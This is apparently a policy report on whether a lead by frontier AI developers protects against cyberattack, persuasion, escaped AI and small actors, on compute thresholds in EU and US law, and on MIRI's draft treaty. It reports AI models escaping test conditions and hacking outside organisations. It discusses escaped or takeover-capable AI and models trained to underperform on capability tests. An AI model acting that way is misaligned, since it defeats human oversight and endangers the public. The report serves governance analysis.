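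The next ability to spread might be taking control of well-protected networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), citing a lag of four to six months, expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

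The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no human or AI team responding to intruders, one security feature was switched off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. This is realistic for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove many safeguards, and the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

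The leader's ability strengthens defence more in computer security than in biology, because a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner. The NCSC's Chichester, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, says the government is finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a follower can.

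But owners also have to fix the flaws. The NCSC wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted none of this advice is new. He also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could already break into some British company networks without human help.

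The present lag probably gives a large technology company enough time to prepare, because it can update its software in a day, but it is too short for a hospital or factory whose equipment hasn't been updated for years. A lead at the frontier doesn't help such places until someone replaces the equipment, so the danger to them depends more on what a small developer's AI can do than on how far it trails.

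Small actors may have to wait longer than these estimates suggest, because the best open-weight models are too large for most people to run. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an analysis by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models. On a general capability index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. A criminal group with some money could overcome this obstacle by renting more chips. In AISI's tests, a long attack run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it matched.

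### Persuasion and economic competition

Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that frontier models were already about as persuasive as people. Open-weight models have since passed those systems in general capability, so any protection the lag gave against AI as persuasive as a human has ended. Having the better model still matters when two campaigns compete for the same voters, but a swindler only has to persuade a victim and doesn't need a better model than anyone else's.

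A stronger model may be better at detecting coordinated disinformation, and a social network could deploy it within weeks. In a private conversation, though, the defender's model may not be present. In the same comment about defensive AI, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such cases appeared. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest public awareness campaigns, labels showing where a video came from and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. New laws and public habits take years to establish, so if a small developer trails by only a few months, there is little time for them.

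Economic competition supports the relative view better than the other harms do. Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to be profitable in law and entertainment, as it is in trading. A leader with a new capability may have a temporary monopoly, while smaller companies specialise in areas it has neglected. If customers can switch easily, the leader can respond quickly to a rival by selling a better product, so even a short lag between them can be enough to protect its position.

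A better system elsewhere does not protect workers, however. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator cares whether a cheap system does the job well enough. Bernardi and colleagues suggest financial compensation, which could in principle leave people better off than their old wages did. Governments would need to pass laws and raise the money, which would probably take years.

### An AI that escapes its developer's control

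Byrnes worries most about careless developers whose AGI acts against everyone's wishes. He guesses that one or a few systems with von Neumann's scientific ability could arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if stronger systems existed elsewhere. If so, loss of control poses the same problem as biological misuse, and threatening the user with prison wouldn't deter the AGI.

The relative view is more plausible for an escaped system that seeks money, chips or influence, because stronger AI systems could compete with it for all three and search for its copies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, prefers defences that protect potential victims, which he compares to armouring sheep instead of hunting down every wolf. Secure computers and disease monitoring would also help against a human attacker, and wouldn't require anyone to find the escaped system first.

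Such a defence still depends on the leaders controlling their own systems. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight in response to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test conditions and hacked outside organisations. The incidents show that it is risky to give a powerful system broad authority to pursue another one, though they don't show that defensive AI is impossible.

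Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have long dealt with people misusing new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues propose audits and human approval of important decisions, but these measures address gradual overreliance on AI, and an escaped system could ignore them. Nobody can therefore say how long an adequate defence would take to deploy. A six-month lag would be enough only if the leading developers learned to control systems that capable within six months and everyone behind them adopted the method.

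## How do compute thresholds hold up as training gets cheaper?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to identify powerful AI models. Before training starts, a developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a company renting out chips can also check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Among models built with similar methods, more compute usually means more capability. It also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

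*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is practical to regulate because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. These advantages shrink as training runs need fewer chips.

### The thresholds in law

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds under its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such a model must also generate language, images or video and do a wide range of tasks, though a model trained with less compute can still qualify. Above the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The July 2026 text on the European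 Commission's *Article 51* page still includes that figure.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing that risk, after considering its abilities, training data and number of users. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

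California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both also reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2023 federal executive order used the same compute threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

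| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | None | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
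| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

At the price used earlier, runs at these three levels cost about $100,000, $10 million and $100 million. A small actor with a budget of $1 million would have to write documentation in Europe but would face none of the duties for dangerous models, unless the Commission designated its model as dangerous.

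### How quickly a line ages

Suppose a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute. This table uses the earlier formula for a steady yearly fall to show how long that requirement would take to drop below three possible thresholds. It includes the slow 1.57× rate from Patel's experiment.

| Yearly fall | Below 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^24 FLOP (a $1 million run) | Below 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
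| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60× | Under 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Kimi K2.5 has already slightly outscored Grok 4, even though its training used a little over half the compute set by the EU's higher threshold and Grok 4's used fifty times that threshold.

Meanwhile, growing budgets push other models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Cheaper chips also let more developers cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run would fall from $10 million to $1 million in about seven years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more developers while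 missing some of the most capable models.

### Is compute a good enough filter?

Sara Hooker thinks governments should rely on compute much less. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker, who led the AI developer Cohere's research lab at the time, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beats Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters.

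The efficiency gain in that comparison is much smaller when measured in compute rather than parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute with a twentieth of the parameters.

Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer, because researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text but are much worse at forecasting when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The American order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded that threshold sixfold without presenting any clear new danger, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below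 half of its training data.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They defend compute only as a first filter, with closer tests used to decide what a developer must do next. European law already works this way for very large online platforms, which have to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. No better measure is available before training, when there is no model to test.

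This answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since later tests can clear them, but it works less well as models need less compute to train. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer has no duty to run the later tests, so they can't correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. That expectation is reasonable if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year but doubtful if it falls by a factor of 10, and it would fail completely if someone found an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects.

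The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one part of a risk index, and Heim and Koessler want capability tests to follow the compute filter. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, also calls for thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting compute. Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the technical problems Hooker describes are real.

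### What the count leaves out

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which would include running a teacher model to produce examples, but that is a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. Even a rule that counted the teacher's training might not push a distilled model over the threshold. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its teacher DeepSeek-R1 and the distillation took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is below the EU's higher threshold.

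Fine-tuning also takes little compute relative to the capability it can add. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The final run for s1, the Stanford model built on Qwen, used only about 10^19 FLOP, so counting it would make no practical difference to a regulator.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because re-measuring thousands of fine-tuned versions would be impractical. To allow for later improvements, they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than otherwise, for example at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. A 10^24 FLOP run costs $1 million, so the lower threshold would bring some small actors under the rules. They also expected pre-training to remain most of total training compute, which is less certain now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

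A model can also perform better by using more compute for each answer, which doesn't add to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could let a model below a threshold match one above it, and cites results on the ARC puzzles that kept improving as compute per answer increased 10,000-fold. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, using 10,000 times the usual compute on a 1,000-token answer would cost about $2, and its training compute would still be 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

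According to the same paper, however, a model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation without a lot of further research. Counting such computation toward the threshold would still be awkward, because it depends on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know in advance and nobody can monitor once the weights are public. As one possible fix, the paper suggests keeping a threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one for some other systems.

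### Two aims that pull the line apart

Governments may want to use a threshold to spot new dangers early. Heim and Pilz expect most of these dangers to appear first in the largest developers' models, so the threshold can rise as those developers spend more. Heim and Koessler describe a version that would automatically be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Based on Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and if the trend continues, it would be near 4 × 10^26 FLOP in autumn 2026. The number of developers covered would stay manageable, and the threshold would probably never cover a small actor.

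But if the purpose is to stop anyone from reaching a particular capability unsupervised, the line has to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. A line that starts at T₀ must be at

T = T₀ / g^t

after t years. Suppose a regulator had chosen 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and wanted to keep covering whatever that much compute could then produce. By autumn 2026, the line would have to be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 3× a year, or 3 × 10^21 at 10×. The corresponding runs cost around $200,000 and $3,000. At the higher figure, the rule would cover nearly every model that the EU counts as general-purpose. At the lower one, it would also cover many students.

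By late 2026, the two aims therefore require compute thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 250. No single threshold can meet both aims, and the factor grows every year.

The AI Act mostly fits the aim of finding new dangers. It defines the capabilities that create systemic risk as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of models may change with the state of the art and as society adapts. A model that was in this class in 2023 could therefore drop out of it and still be just as useful to a criminal. The Act is less clear about whether its compute threshold should rise or fall. It tells the Commission to update the threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that protects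 against a fixed capability, but cheaper hardware isn't, and Heim and Koessler suspect that hardware efficiency was included because of a misunderstanding.

A compute threshold doesn't necessarily have to keep falling forever. Heim and Koessler point out that the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, because society may become better at dealing with a capability. For example, once hospitals have replaced their vulnerable equipment, the government could stop tracking the models able to attack the old machines. The threshold would have to keep falling for much longer for biological misuse, where defences take years.

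### Repairing the rules

The simplest fix is to revise the threshold regularly, but legislatures and agencies are slow. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament and national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold in six months. California requires an annual review starting in 2027, but the review can only recommend changes to lawmakers. Heim and Koessler propose checking thresholds at least every couple of months.

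The Commission has shown little urgency about updating the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

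Hooker would make the adjustment automatic. Each year, regulators would examine the 5% to 10% of models that score highest on a risk index, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would give new safety agencies a predictable amount of work. But this relative cutoff wouldn't help against a fixed danger, because if every model improved, one able to assist a biological attack could fall out of the top 10% without becoming safer.

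Another option is to set the threshold in effective compute, which gives more weight to more efficient runs. Regulators would need to know how much weight to add, but estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from 3× to 60×. After three years, two regulators using opposite ends of that range would disagree by a factor of 8,000. Measuring a particular developer's efficiency would also require access to its secret methods. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute in their own safety policies, but they advise governments not to use it yet.

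Capability tests avoid the need to measure training compute, since a model that can plan an attack is dangerous however little compute was used to train it. But tests can miss abilities, developers can train a model to do badly on them, and they give results only after training. A small actor below the threshold also has no reason to tell anyone that it has a model to test. If it publishes the weights, a government laboratory can examine them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but by then nobody can withdraw them.

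Rules could instead apply to companies, based on what they spend on AI each year. A large developer couldn't escape such a rule by training its best model more cheaply. DeepSeek's R1 falls below the EU's higher compute threshold, but SemiAnalysis estimates that the company had spent over $500 million on hardware. A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with nothing on sale, such as Flapping Airplanes, which a revenue test would miss. This is probably the best fix for supervising the frontier, because it covers the organisations most likely to find new dangers, but it would not cover a dozen people with a good algorithm and $1 million.

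Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, so they can slow developers beyond the reach of domestic law. Sanderson and colleagues argue that the controls mainly hold back improvements that need large amounts of compute, while improvements that work at any scale continue. As evidence that controls can't stop progress, they point out that DeepSeek needed 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, while Meta, using better chips, needed 30.8 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

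DeepSeek's V3 doesn't fit their distinction neatly. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a design they class as dependent on large compute, yet DeepSeek used it successfully despite the export controls. A method can need far more compute than a hobbyist has but far less than a company can get under the controls. The controls still matter, since DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. They probably hold back a restricted company most when a new method saves much more compute in the largest runs than in smaller ones.

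The argument hardly applies to small actors, because someone in a country that can buy chips freely can rent enough of them for a $1 million run from an ordinary cloud company.

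## What could governments do if a few graphics cards were enough?

If someone publishes the kind of low-compute learning algorithm that Byrnes expects, governments will have to deal with the tens of thousands of groups that he thinks could use it to train a superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would be "only marginally helpful" to governments, since a developer might need only ten H100s.

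Sales of graphics cards suggest that a shortage of hardware wouldn't limit how many groups could train an AGI. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. Ten of these cards running at full speed would take about nine months to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP, Byrnes's guess at the training compute for AGI. Those sales, of just one model in its first few months, would supply 13,000 groups with ten cards each. Far fewer people would have the skill and the wish to train an AGI, though a published program would reduce the skill needed.

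### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the general problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't prevent this by guarding uranium, and among the millions of people able to make a bomb, a few would use one. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, but people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

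Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause enormous harm. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved it, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

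The risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many groups have a dangerous system. If each group independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one is about 1% with ten groups and over 99.99% with 10,000.

Unlike with the imaginary bomb made of glass and metal, a careless AGI developer could cause a disaster without wanting one, so the threat of punishment would deter fewer people. But AGI could also help with defence, which the bomb can't do.

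One of Bostrom's options is to slow the development and spread of dangerous knowledge while speeding up protective technologies. Another is policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them, software analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. A milder version for graphics cards might require owners to register them and accept home inspections.

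Even the milder version would intrude on millions of people who only want to play games, and it would have to be extremely reliable. If 10,000 groups tried to train a dangerous system and police stopped 99% of them, 100 would still succeed. The main criticism is that a government with such powers could use them to crush its opponents, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. Byrnes says that if one gaming PC were enough, the world would be ungovernable without "totalitarian-level surveillance", which he doesn't recommend.

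Bostrom's remaining option, stronger global governance, would stop developers from moving to a country with weaker rules. It would also require states to give up some control over their own affairs, and one important country could undermine it by refusing to take part.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has written a draft treaty that combines global coordination with limits on research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades. The team thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, and argues that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

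The draft sets these limits on training a new model. The times for 16 H100s are the team's own and assume efficient low-precision arithmetic.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 4 years |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the run in advance, get approval from US and Chinese inspectors, use only approved methods | A week to two years | 4 to 400 years |
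| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Over two years | Over 400 years |

People could keep using existing models, but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Owners would also have to keep any linked group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

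The MIRI team chose low limits on compute because nobody knows how much a dangerous system needs. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but say those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

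These limits are severe for language models, since sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to match Grok 4's training compute. But they would do little to restrict Byrnes's algorithm, because 2 × 10^22 FLOP is a fiftieth of the banned amount. The developer would have to report the run, but could finish it in about two weeks on unmonitored chips.

The draft therefore also restricts research, for three reasons. The first is that the limit on unmonitored chips, like any compute threshold aimed at a fixed capability, must fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about a fifth of an H100 after four years. If it improved tenfold a year, the limit would fall that far in less than two years. According to MIRI's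 *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the rule would by then cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Their second reason is that sudden advances would give much less warning than a steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their third reason is that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than present methods, which is the scenario Byrnes describes.

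### A ban on efficient algorithms

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways of training outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which topics to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. The team says the body might later restrict brain-inspired AI and the mapping of neural connections, which would cover Flourish's kind of research.

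To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The team admits that an alternative approach might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

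The ban would greatly hinder science. Scher and colleagues hope to spare other fields but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". It would also restrict liberty, with measures including penalties for publishing and government records of where researchers work. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. That argument is weaker if training is very cheap, because thousands of groups could then build a superintelligence, unless the first to succeed quickly stopped the rest.

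International enforcement would also be hard. The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, although the United States and China could agree to raise the limit. It permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. An attack might work against a large data centre, but ten graphics cards could be in any house or office. According to MIRI's blog, its technical team has also studied whether governments could detect banned training spread over many sites.

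Byrnes thinks restrictions on this kind of research are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He finds it hard to imagine governments treating papers about toy models like nuclear secrets. He says American export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread before a court found them unconstitutional. Scher and colleagues instead cite American controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for restricting research. The precedent shows that a government can impose such rules, but it is poor evidence that the rules would stop a useful idea from spreading.

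Nuclear secrecy is a better precedent, because since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. But a bomb maker also needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who learned Byrnes's algorithm would need only ordinary computers.

Governments might be able to slow this research without banning it, by restricting large training runs. AI companies would then have less money for researchers and experiments, and less capable AI systems to help with the work. Fewer people would look for efficient methods, including ones that need few chips. This is plausible because much of the money now going to start-ups such as Flapping Airplanes probably depends on the wider enthusiasm for AI.

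Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, found evidence that the effect might be modest. Half of the 36 improvements he studied would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight H100s, or more total compute than GPT-2's training took. Restrictions aimed at language models could also push researchers towards alternatives. Byrnes says many of the people looking for these alternatives already present their work as a safer kind of AI, and he expects regulators to believe them.

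A ban would still reduce the number of researchers working on the topic, because most want legal jobs, funding and credit for their work. That could delay the discovery by years, but it couldn't guarantee that a small group would never make it. The value of the delay would depend on how people used the time.

### Defences and protective AI

Defensive preparation, such as the stockpiles and secure computers discussed earlier, restricts liberty the least of these options, because governments can do it without watching anyone's research. It costs public money, and disease monitoring raises some privacy concerns, but it mostly benefits science.

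The main criticism of preparation is that it might not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Their argument is persuasive for a superintelligence that can invent new weapons, but less so for a system with roughly human abilities. If training becomes very cheap, preparation is more useful than monitoring because it doesn't depend on finding every developer.

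The first powerful AI systems could strengthen these defences. Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved systems could use up the opportunities a hostile one would need to grow. They could secure badly protected chips, for example, or take profitable trades first. Byrnes doubts this would work if AI went from nearly useless to vastly superhuman within two years, because so many new opportunities would appear at once.

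He also considers a single AI system that secures every data centre on Earth, or destroys the chips, and then deletes itself. This might spare people from permanent surveillance. But the system would need the power to overrule every government, and a mistake in its design could be impossible to correct. Destroying the chips would also end most AI research and many other uses of computers. Putting the system under human control wouldn't remove the danger, because its owners could use the same power to take over.

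### What to do before the answer is known

Nobody knows whether Byrnes's algorithm exists, so the measures that make most sense now are those that would be useful either way, such as defensive preparation. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips and AI research at home, sharing limited information and developing ways to check compliance, then negotiate binding limits later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that research and government action in the near term could make future agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security concern.

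Governments could also measure efficiency directly by having a public laboratory train models each year with the best published methods, at a few fixed budgets, and test them on private tasks. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 at the price used earlier, so the programme would be cheap even if it included unusual methods that large companies ignore.

The clearest early sign would be a system that starts from random parameters and learns many different skills from about as much experience as an animal gets, using no more computation than the animal's brain. Independent researchers would need to repeat the result on unfamiliar tasks. A theory of the cortex that worked when programmed would also be strong evidence, as would a method whose advantage over the transformer grew quickly across a series of small training runs. If a group with such results suddenly stopped publishing, officials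 would have reason to ask why.

Byrnes expects little warning. He thinks that shortly before superintelligence, the method might have a few good benchmark results and some enthusiastic supporters, but interest few others. A commenter on his essay expects more gradual development, and thinks somebody would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming card was enough. The commenter also estimated that a Go program like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled play to far beyond the best human. If a new algorithm followed the same pattern, monitoring large data centres would be much more useful than Byrnes suggests, because governments could find the method while it still needed a large cluster.

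A public demonstration would settle much of the argument, but by then anyone could copy the method. So governments would need to give researchers a confidential way to report a dangerous discovery before publishing it. The MIRI draft includes such a channel, and a country could set one up without banning any research. The channel would depend on researchers recognising the danger, but Byrnes thinks many of those closest to such a discovery sincerely believe their work makes AI safer.
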